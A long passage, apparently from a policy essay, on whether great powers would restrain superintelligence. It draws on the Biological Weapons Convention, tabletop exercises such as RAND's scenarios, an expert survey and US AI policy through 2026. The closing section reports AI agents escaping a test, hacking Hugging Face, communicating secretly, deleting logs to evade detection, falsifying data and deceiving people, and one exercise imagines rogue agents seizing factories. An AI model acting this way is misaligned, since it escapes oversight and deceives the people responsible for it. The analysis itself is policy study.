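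Nixon was not worried about falling behind. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs opposed keeping a full biological capability. The National Security Council spent most of its November 18 meeting on chemical weapons. Nixon announced his decision a week later, less than seven months after Laird's request.

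In the earlier illustration of an AI race, a state that feared losing control enough always did better to hold back. The United States was in the same position with biological weapons, but for a different reason. Winning a biological arms race was worth almost nothing to it. Few people who take superintelligence seriously would say that winning a race to build it is worth so little.

### A treaty without inspectors

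Britain had separated biological weapons from chemical ones so that governments could ban biological weapons first, since they were easier to ban. The United States then made the same separation in its own policy. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) begins with an order to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and to call the biological part a research programme. Nixon also decided to associate the United States with the British draft convention.

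Moscow wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together until March 1971, when it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. The superpowers then agreed on a text, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* describes it as the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The convention took effect in March 1975 and had 189 members by May 2025.

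Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention has no inspectors. Members may keep dangerous microbes for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on what its staff intend, which an inspector cannot see. Soviet governments had also resisted foreign inspection for decades. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. In 1946 Bernard Baruch had tried to abolish the veto in cases involving atomic weapons.

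*The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) calls the Biological Weapons Convention fundamentally flawed and blames compromises that the great powers made for their own security. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, the convention still lacks a standing verification system, though the United States has recently moved to monitor compliance using AI.

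The United States could accept a treaty without checks because it had already given up its own biological weapons and did not think such weapons would add much to the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Their low value made a ban possible and made cheating seem tolerable.

### The secret Soviet programme

Soviet leaders greatly expanded their biological weapons programme from about 1973, soon after signing the convention. They assigned much of the work to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, describes the Soviet programme as the only one to approach the destructive capacity of nuclear weapons.

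The National Security Council staff warned in 1969 that intelligence about biological weapons was "necessarily very limited". Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but understood little of its scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

The programme existed partly because many Soviet officials believed Nixon's renunciation was a trick and Washington was cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, later said he had believed in a hidden American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

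The National Security Council staff had foreseen this problem. They wrote that a defensive policy would be credible only after further decisions about the stockpile, the arsenal at Pine Bluff in Arkansas and the openness of Fort Detrick, the main laboratory, in Maryland. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile and gave part of Fort Detrick to cancer researchers. These steps were costly and visible, so they should have been more convincing than a speech. But a government can destroy old weapons while developing new ones elsewhere, and Soviet leaders could easily imagine this because they were hiding a programme of their own.

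American conduct also gave Moscow some grounds for suspicion. The United States continued defensive research, which can look much like preparation for an attack. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that CIA officers had kept a small stock of toxins against Nixon's orders. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that American double agents fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If so, one part of the government was undermining another's effort to convince Moscow that the programme had ended.

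Suspicion of Washington can explain only part of the Soviet violation, because the programme was already decades old and many officers and scientists had built careers in it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the leadership that the country had fallen behind in genetics and that military money could help it catch up. He cited a foreign lead to get funding for research he wanted, much as Robert Kahn at DARPA pointed to Japan. Even if distrust of Washington was not the original motive, it at least made the violation easier to justify.

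### The accident at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had argued for the American renunciation, found this explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city and established that the victims had breathed in anthrax from the facility.

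Sverdlovsk is a rare case of a government seeing a biological weapon kill its own citizens. Soviet leaders hid the cause and continued the programme for more than a decade. The accident was small enough to conceal, and admitting it would have revealed that they had broken the convention. Their secrecy kept the clearest warning of the danger from the public and probably from many officials. An AI developer working on a secret national project might have the same reason to hide an early loss of control.

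Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's leader in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, he admitted as president of Russia that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and that the military had caused the outbreak. He banned the programme by decree in April. In September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits lapsed within a few years and foreign experts never entered Russia's main military laboratories.

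A government that fears AI could draw conflicting lessons from these events. The American decision shows that a great power can stop dangerous work without waiting for its rival, and that this can help to produce a treaty. The Soviet response shows that the rival may suspect that the halt is cover for secret work and expand its own. An American pause in AI development would be especially easy to doubt because AI companies would probably keep their chips, researchers and existing models, whereas in the 1970s the United States at least had weapons to destroy.

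A state can still stop developing a weapon if it would remain secure even if a rival cheated. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about two decades, but American security did not depend on detecting the violation, because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. If the military argument is right, a state that paused while its rival secretly built a superintelligence would have no such protection.

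### Fear of the rival and fear of the threat

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when leaders persuade an audience that a threat justifies measures outside normal politics, and "macrosecuritisation" when the threat is to all humanity. Sears's dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, compares three cases: the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

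No world government exists to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so in Sears's theory the success of macrosecuritisation depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders may describe a danger as a threat to humanity, which encourages cooperation, or as a threat to the nation, which encourages rivalry. Sears considers three influences on this choice: how stable the balance of power is, what powerful domestic groups want, and what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritisation fails when these influences lead governments to fear "the Other" more than the shared danger.

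The theory fits the two historical cases reasonably well. By 1972 both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, which made the balance fairly stable. Hardly anyone in the American government fought to keep biological weapons, and Nixon saw no use for them. In 1946 the American monopoly on the bomb was temporary, so the balance was about to shift, and leaders on both sides wanted the weapon.

Belfield questions whether the convention was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated on such a large scale. The answer depends on whether Sears's theory is meant to explain what states agree to or what they do. The superpowers agreed to treat biological weapons as a danger to everyone, but only one of them behaved accordingly. Belfield suggests the limits on missile defences as a better example of cooperation. But those limits kept each superpower able to destroy the other, so they addressed each side's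 fear of its rival as well as any concern for humanity.

Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and the AI case ended too early to be a fair test. Sears completed the dissertation in 2022, when few leaders probably thought superintelligence was near enough to require a decision. Their inaction may show only that they did not yet believe in the danger. The theory still gives reason to expect trouble later, because recursive self-improvement could make the balance of power very unstable just as the risk of losing control became hard to deny.

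### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and studies one case, the atomic bomb. It asks why governments adopted such a dangerous weapon and then could not give it up. Rendall gives two answers in a summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*.

When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. Many scientists and some politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, governments had built their armies and alliances around the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to control as its dangers become clearer.

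The other answer is that nuclear weapons seem useful. Many people believe they make major wars less frequent, but that a war would be much worse if deterrence ever failed. The chance of failure in any one year may be low, which tempts each government to leave the problem to the next. If the risk were 1% a year, a figure used here only for illustration, the chance of a nuclear war would be about 4% during a four-year presidential term, 55% over 80 years and 87% over two centuries. A president who relies on nuclear weapons therefore gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later generations.

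Rendall does not think that people consciously reason in this selfish way. Surveys from the Cold War and since suggest that many Americans and Russians believe nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. Respondents tended to see it as a distant worry that they could do nothing about. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), Rendall warns that governments may keep prioritizing more urgent matters until nuclear war breaks out.

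In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) also find that attempts to get states to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as an emergency for all humanity have failed, and that policymakers tend to "eternalize" such threats. Governments have lived with both dangers for decades, so these cases may be a better guide to slow risks than to sudden ones.

Superintelligence may be one of the sudden ones. The danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons do, but many people expect the danger from superintelligence to peak around the time somebody builds it. If Paul Christiano is right that there is about a one-in-three chance of this within a year, a president cannot leave the problem to a successor. Rendall's explanation for delay would then be much weaker.

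Rendall replies that aligning AI may be a long and messy process, with no single moment at which the danger ends, and that a solution might not last. To show how this could tempt developers, he borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, but the ladder explodes when someone reaches the top, and nobody knows which rung is the last. Each step might look like a reasonable gamble even if the whole climb was almost certain to end in disaster.

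Rendall and colleagues add that if the first AGI behaved well, leaders might grow complacent and conclude that they had solved the problem, just as decades without nuclear war have encouraged people to trust deterrence. Even a president who remained afraid might feel helpless, because stopping American companies would not stop Chinese ones.

All this counts against the claim that fear of losing control will force governments to act. A government can knowingly tolerate a shared danger for decades, and Soviet leaders continued their biological weapons program even after an accident killed their own citizens. But neither Sears nor Rendall studied a government whose leaders believed their own project would probably destroy the country within a few years.

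Rivals can sometimes reduce a shared danger without agreeing to stop competing. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues likewise recommend sharing methods of aligning AI, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Sharing them would not require inspectors, because a country that received a working method would have its own reasons to use it. But safer AI might make both governments more willing to race.

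## What officials do in exercises about advanced AI

No government has yet had to respond to a superintelligence that its leaders believed was close. Researchers have run exercises in which officials and experts act as if their government were in that position. These exercises are the closest thing to experiments on whether a great power would stay neutral.

The research organisation RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions in about a year, which covered nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. A session lasts two hours, so the average group had 13 or 14 players.

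The players usually act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who meet to advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players discuss what the crisis means, consider options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. The facilitator then asks what they think of their earlier advice.

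A notetaker records the discussion. After several runs of a scenario, RAND analysts who observed the sessions compare the notes and look for the judgments that the players' decisions depended on. They also list the powers and plans that players wished the government had. The results are therefore mostly statements about what "many participants" or "all exercises" had in common, without votes or percentages. Girven says the aim is to prepare for a crisis, not to predict one, so using the sessions to forecast a government's behaviour goes beyond their intended purpose.

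### Two crash programmes

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

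Players disagreed about how to respond, largely because they disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage and about how dangerous AI itself might be. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended holding back China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

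This is roughly what the earlier game of an AI race would predict. Both groups had abandoned neutrality.

Some of the players' proposals would look ordinary outside the exercise. In response to a Chinese national programme, players often suggested helping American companies through more investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving AI developers access to sensitive or even classified data. Because a government might relax energy rules for purely commercial reasons, an observer who saw only the new energy policy might not realise that the government had stopped being neutral.

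The Two Moonshots scenario did not tell players whether China could finish its programme in the planned 12 months or whether the American company had really built AGI. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to work out how long a lead would last. Roosevelt's advisers needed the same kind of answer about the atomic bomb, and they went 21 months without a convincing one, which is longer than China's whole planned programme in the scenario.

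### An attack by an unknown enemy

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

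RAND ran this scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In *Infinite Potential*, a companion to the report on Two Moonshots, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the United States should do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
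| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

The United States could not do all of this at once. If it rushed forces to the Taiwan Strait, it would have little hope of close cooperation with Beijing against an escaped AI. Players in every run therefore wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

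Players said they would favour a more aggressive response if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming. This is worrying because a government would know least about its enemy in the first days of such a crisis, when it might also be most inclined to attack.

Once players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups said cooperation with China would be vital. They wanted Washington to set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. One group added that leaders might have no safe way to talk if they waited, because the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications by the second turn.

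This is the clearest evidence from the exercises that fear of the technology can override fear of a rival. But the players still feared China, and they also asked for ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. They wanted to cooperate on containing an AI that was already loose, which is much easier to agree on than a halt to building new ones.

In every group, at least some players argued that the United States would need its own AI to defend against attacks like this, and wanted a plan to develop and deploy it quickly. So some people responded to an AI that had escaped human control by arguing for more AI. Defensive software may be far less dangerous than superintelligence, but a government that urgently needed it might be reluctant to restrain the companies that could supply it.

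The exercise also made the decision easier than it would be in reality. The expert briefing the players told them as fact that the AI was acting on its own. A president would hear this from analysts who might be wrong, and would then have to convince Beijing, which could reasonably suspect that an American weapon had gone out of control.

Of the 50 players in the four groups, 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in the same run. Another run had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. All four groups wanted to know who was responsible and saw a need to work with China, so these responses do not seem to depend on experience in government. That also makes the exercises weaker evidence of how officials in particular think than RAND's mock committee might suggest.

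### Restraining AI or preparing for its effects

The players in Robot Insurgency faced an AI that had already escaped. In Viral Uplift, AI remains under human control, but people misuse it. Somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped create, causing a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, a considerably larger set of exercises than the other two.

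Here the players had a strong reason to restrain AI development, but they disagreed about whether to do it. They argued over whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made existing methods more effective, whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security.

Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which a government could provide without slowing any AI company. The choice resembles Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy. It makes sense against a virus, because doctors can detect and treat an infection whoever designed the virus, but it would be less useful against a superintelligence that was trying to defeat the defences.

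### When somebody plays the rival

In Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, every player advised the American president and nobody represented China. The exercises could therefore show what the United States might do first, but not how China would respond or whether the two countries would drive each other towards war.

In an older game, Intelligence Rising, players represent both the American and Chinese governments, as well as technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. All are trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

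The games usually turned into races. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often neglected it in private. American companies sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. Governments were slow and mostly reacted to events. Spying was widespread, and the theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events. Players also fought over Taiwan in some games, but disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it.

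The races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. That supports the military argument and is close to the behaviour MAIM predicts. But the games give less support to the idea of a single winner, because several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time.

Cooperation was difficult and usually required a government to take charge of its companies, either by nationalising them, which was easier for the Chinese players, or through a public–private partnership, which suited the American ones. Even when the teams agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they often deceived one another. Yet games with a good outcome almost always involved some coordination between rivals. The facilitators came to think that agreements to coordinate had to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. The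 commitment problem makes that guarantee hard to believe, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied such agreements enough.

An exercise in Paris shows how trying to block a rival could make matters worse. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team cut off all chip exports to China in a scenario set in 2026. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Both teams believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain enormous power, and neither was willing to let the other have it.

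The moderator's announcement also shows that the people running a game like this partly decide which actions are dangerous, so a war over Taiwan may reflect their expectations as much as the players' choices. The designers of Intelligence Rising wanted to explore possible futures, but also to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The published findings come from structured interviews with the three senior facilitators, not from a count of what happened in each game. They are useful as the impressions of people who had watched the same situation many times, but they can't show how often a real race would lead to war.

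Organizers also struggle to find people who can play China convincingly. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, held an exercise about cyberattacks with members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a bipartisan group playing the United States against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may imitate China's past hacking better than an American volunteer could, but there are no past Chinese responses to superintelligence to train it on.

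### What the scenarios take for granted

A more basic problem than who plays China is that the exercises give players much of the belief that needs testing. Whether great powers stay neutral depends partly on whether their leaders ever take superintelligence seriously. RAND tells its players that AGI is perhaps a year away, or that AI agents have seized factories. Its exercises can then show what someone might do with that belief, but not whether a president would hold it. Two Moonshots is a better test of this because it let players doubt both the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim.

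A crisis meeting also encourages players to act, because the facilitator asks them what the president should do and gives them a list of options. A player who thought the government should leave the matter to the market would be working against the purpose of the meeting. Players might choose neutrality far more often in an exercise about an ordinary budget review, in which AI was one item among 20.

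The choice of players may push in the same direction. For Robot Insurgency, RAND looked for officials from agencies involved in AI policy or national security, and for others who had shown an interest in AI. It deliberately included some without technical expertise, but anyone who thought the subject was a waste of time could decline. The players also faced no real consequences for sending ships to Taiwan or trusting Beijing. That could have made them too aggressive or too trusting, and it is difficult to know which.

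Most of these players were probably American, although researchers have begun to hold exercises elsewhere. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used RAND's method with groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who were asked to act as cabinet members. In spring 2025 the Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). In the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately. These exercises can show how a middle power might prepare, but a comparable series with Chinese officials would reveal much more about whether great powers will stay neutral.

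Even so, the change between turns in Robot Insurgency is informative. The same people found that they needed China's help one imaginary week later, after learning that the attacker was an AI. Their nationality, their interest in the subject and the lack of real danger were the same in both turns, so none of these can easily explain the change. But the exercise was not a controlled experiment, because every group received the news in the same order and the crisis had grown worse by the second turn. A better test would have some groups face a Chinese attack and others a rogue AI attack that does identical damage. Smith and colleagues suggest something similar for future runs, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure.

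### What practitioners believe when nobody gives them a scenario

Surveys can measure the beliefs that are assumed in exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had done so for ten years (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

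| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will systems like AGI exist? | 63% say by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will systems like ASI follow? | About five years later |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers run from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2050? | A quarter of respondents say 10% or more |
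| What are the top three threats from advanced AI? | 72% include misuse by adversaries, 51% disinformation, and 39% people gradually ceding agency to AI |
| Will AI increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China? | 54% say yes |
| Could operators regain control of an AI agent that exceeded its limits? | 48% say it depends entirely on implementation; 26% say it would be difficult or impossible |

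On these figures, losing control of AI is already a credible possibility to many people who advise governments. 87% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Only a quarter saw a similar chance of a global catastrophe, even over the longer period to 2050. If the same people answered both questions, at least three in five saw such a chance of losing control but not of a catastrophe.

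They must therefore expect most losses of control to be limited or reversible. A practitioner who pictures loss of control as a serious accident that engineers eventually fix could think it quite likely and still want to race.

Misuse by adversaries ranked far above people ceding agency to AI in the list of threats, which suggests that fear of rivals is also more widespread than fear of the technology. These answers fit Nathan Sears's theory of why governments neglect shared dangers. But the comparison is rough, because ceding agency gradually is a different worry from a sudden loss of control.

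The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable. Its organisers had in mind Arthur Compton and the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, although respondents had only their own judgment to rely on, without a calculation like Compton's. Of those who gave both a limit and an estimate of the actual risk, 61% put the risk at or above their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say at one point that most respondents believe the risk exceeds their limit, but the figure doesn't quite support this, because it includes people whose estimate equalled their limit.

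Respondents generally preferred more caution in balancing speed and safety, and would not have prioritized general-purpose, highly autonomous AI. They had little confidence that institutions could provide the safeguards they wanted. In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, treat this gap between judgment and action as the most important finding. It is a reason not to assume that a government will do what its experts recommend. The respondents write threat assessments and advise on policy, but the president decides, and Trump has dismissed fears about AI.

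The sample was not random. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they probably took advanced AI more seriously than most of their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence banned, supported the survey. But the survey closed before a series of disclosures in July and August about AI agents that had broken out of their tests, and respondents might have given more worried answers a month later.

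The dates that respondents gave may matter more than their estimates of risk. Most expected AGI by about 2032 and superintelligence around 2037, while some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher as early as 2027. An official who accepts the later dates can believe that superintelligence is coming and still leave it for another administration, much as German officials put off the atomic bomb in 1942. Some of RAND's players, faced with a Chinese programme due to finish in 12 months, were ready to bypass the government's normal procedures. They might have been far more patient if they had been told it would take ten years.

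## The United States, 2022–2026

The United States made its first large departure from neutrality in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It has since tried to build advanced AI, block rivals from building it and restrain the technology, often at the same time and for different reasons.

| Date | Measure | Kind | Likeliest main motive |
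|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Block | Military rivalry |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Build and block | Rivalry and commerce |
| December 2025 | Approval of H200 chip sales to China | Relaxes a block | Commerce |
| May 2026 | Agreements to put eight companies' AI on classified networks | Build | Military rivalry |
| June 2026 | Government review of frontier models before release | Restrain | Fear of AI-assisted hacking |
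| June 2026 | Order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models | Block in law, restrain in effect | Fear of AI-assisted hacking |
| September 2026 | Accord with six companies | Restrain, voluntarily | Public alarm |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms | Block | Military rivalry |
| Reported December 2026 | Request to pause cryptography research | Restrain | Fear of code-breaking and Chinese theft |

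### The chip controls of 2022

Earlier U.S. restrictions had named particular Chinese firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the October 2022 controls a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind frontier AI in general. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who says "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. At the time, many experts believed that models would keep improving as long as developers trained them with more data and computing power. If they were right, a country without the best chips would fall steadily behind.

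It is less clear whether anyone had superintelligence in mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that concern about AGI was part of the motive and, following WIRED, traces the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. But the prospect of better military AI alone would have been reason enough to restrict the chips.

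According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. It became popular in Washington to think that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. These claims make up most of the military argument. The administration tightened export controls on chips in 2023 and added a broader "diffusion rule" in January 2025. Brookings attributes both to the hope that American firms would reach superintelligence first. Biden's officials also worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but Axios reporters, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), recalled that in private "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us".

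### Building through companies

In 2024 the congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Washington has not literally followed that advice, and private companies still build the models. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts their planned spending at over $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. The government has little need to run its own project when it can rely on so much private money.

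The federal government has tried to remove obstacles to AI development. President Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and his administration published its AI Action Plan in July. The Cipher Brief's article criticises the plan for treating AI as a decisive race with Beijing, like the race to build the atomic bomb, and one that requires the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny chips to China. In November the government launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* describes an order issued on December 11 to "sustain and enhance" American dominance by opposing state AI laws. The order created a task force to challenge those laws in court and put some states' broadband funds at risk.

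The stated purpose of this deregulation was national dominance, though AI companies had wanted lighter rules anyway, and nobody outside the White House can tell how much each reason counted. Deregulation of this kind would be compatible with neutrality if its purpose were only to help business.

The Pentagon's motives are plainer. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to lift its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that might have compelled the company to hand over its technology. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk (Tom's Hardware, *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*,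 2026). In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

### Selling chips to China, then closing a loophole

In December 2025 Trump instead loosened export controls by approving sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip that is powerful but well below the company's best. According to Brookings, exports could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, sellers had to check that buyers were not military, and the US government would collect 25% of the price. By late February 2026 no chips had been delivered, because both countries were still reviewing the sales.

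Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". He and Tal Feldman argued in January that the right policy depends largely on whether AI is about to accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. Brookings accepted that framing and sided with Trump, arguing that progress had hit a wall. That premise proved false in 2026, so by the same reasoning the case for strict controls is now stronger. The approval is also good evidence that Trump did not expect a rival's superintelligence to leave the United States defenceless. A president who did would be unlikely to let that rival buy chips in return for a quarter of the price.

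The rule of November 16, 2026, addressed a gap in the controls that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. It took effect three days later and exempted companies based in the United States, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The motive was rivalry, but Trump's cabinet disagreed about how far to take it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. Trump put off tougher limits before meeting President Xi Jinping that week, and said he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that the next two or three years will decide everything.

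### The turn to vetting

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had shown almost no interest in restraining American AI developers. Anthropic's Mythos model changed that because it could exploit software flaws faster than any earlier system. In May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review of new models, which Tom's Hardware described as a reversal. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release.

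Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to Tech Policy Press, the company could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) traces to Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models. Commerce lifted the order on June 30. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners, and OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent.

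Washington had thus restrained an American company at home with an export control, the tool it had used to block China. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that the review process had no legal basis and rested only on government pressure and the companies' judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The White House then decided to keep the framework secret. In September, a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

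The review may be meant to help the state as much as to restrain the companies. Semafor's *View* suggests that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help it attack foreign networks as well as defend American ones. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA both tests models for danger and breaks into foreign computers, so it has two reasons to want that access.

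Still, the review does slow some models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the process to "a secret regulatory regime". The orders and the secrecy suggest that officials took the danger of AI-assisted hacking much more seriously than the president's public remarks implied.

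### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of a more powerful model. OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped until Hugging Face told it. An independent investigation found that the agents had discovered a way to communicate secretly, coordinated the attack, and edited and deleted their activity logs to avoid detection (Los Angeles Times, *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*). OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases in which agents had hidden their tracks, falsified data or written instructions meant to free themselves from their constraints. Anthropic's agents had set up fake profiles to deceive people.

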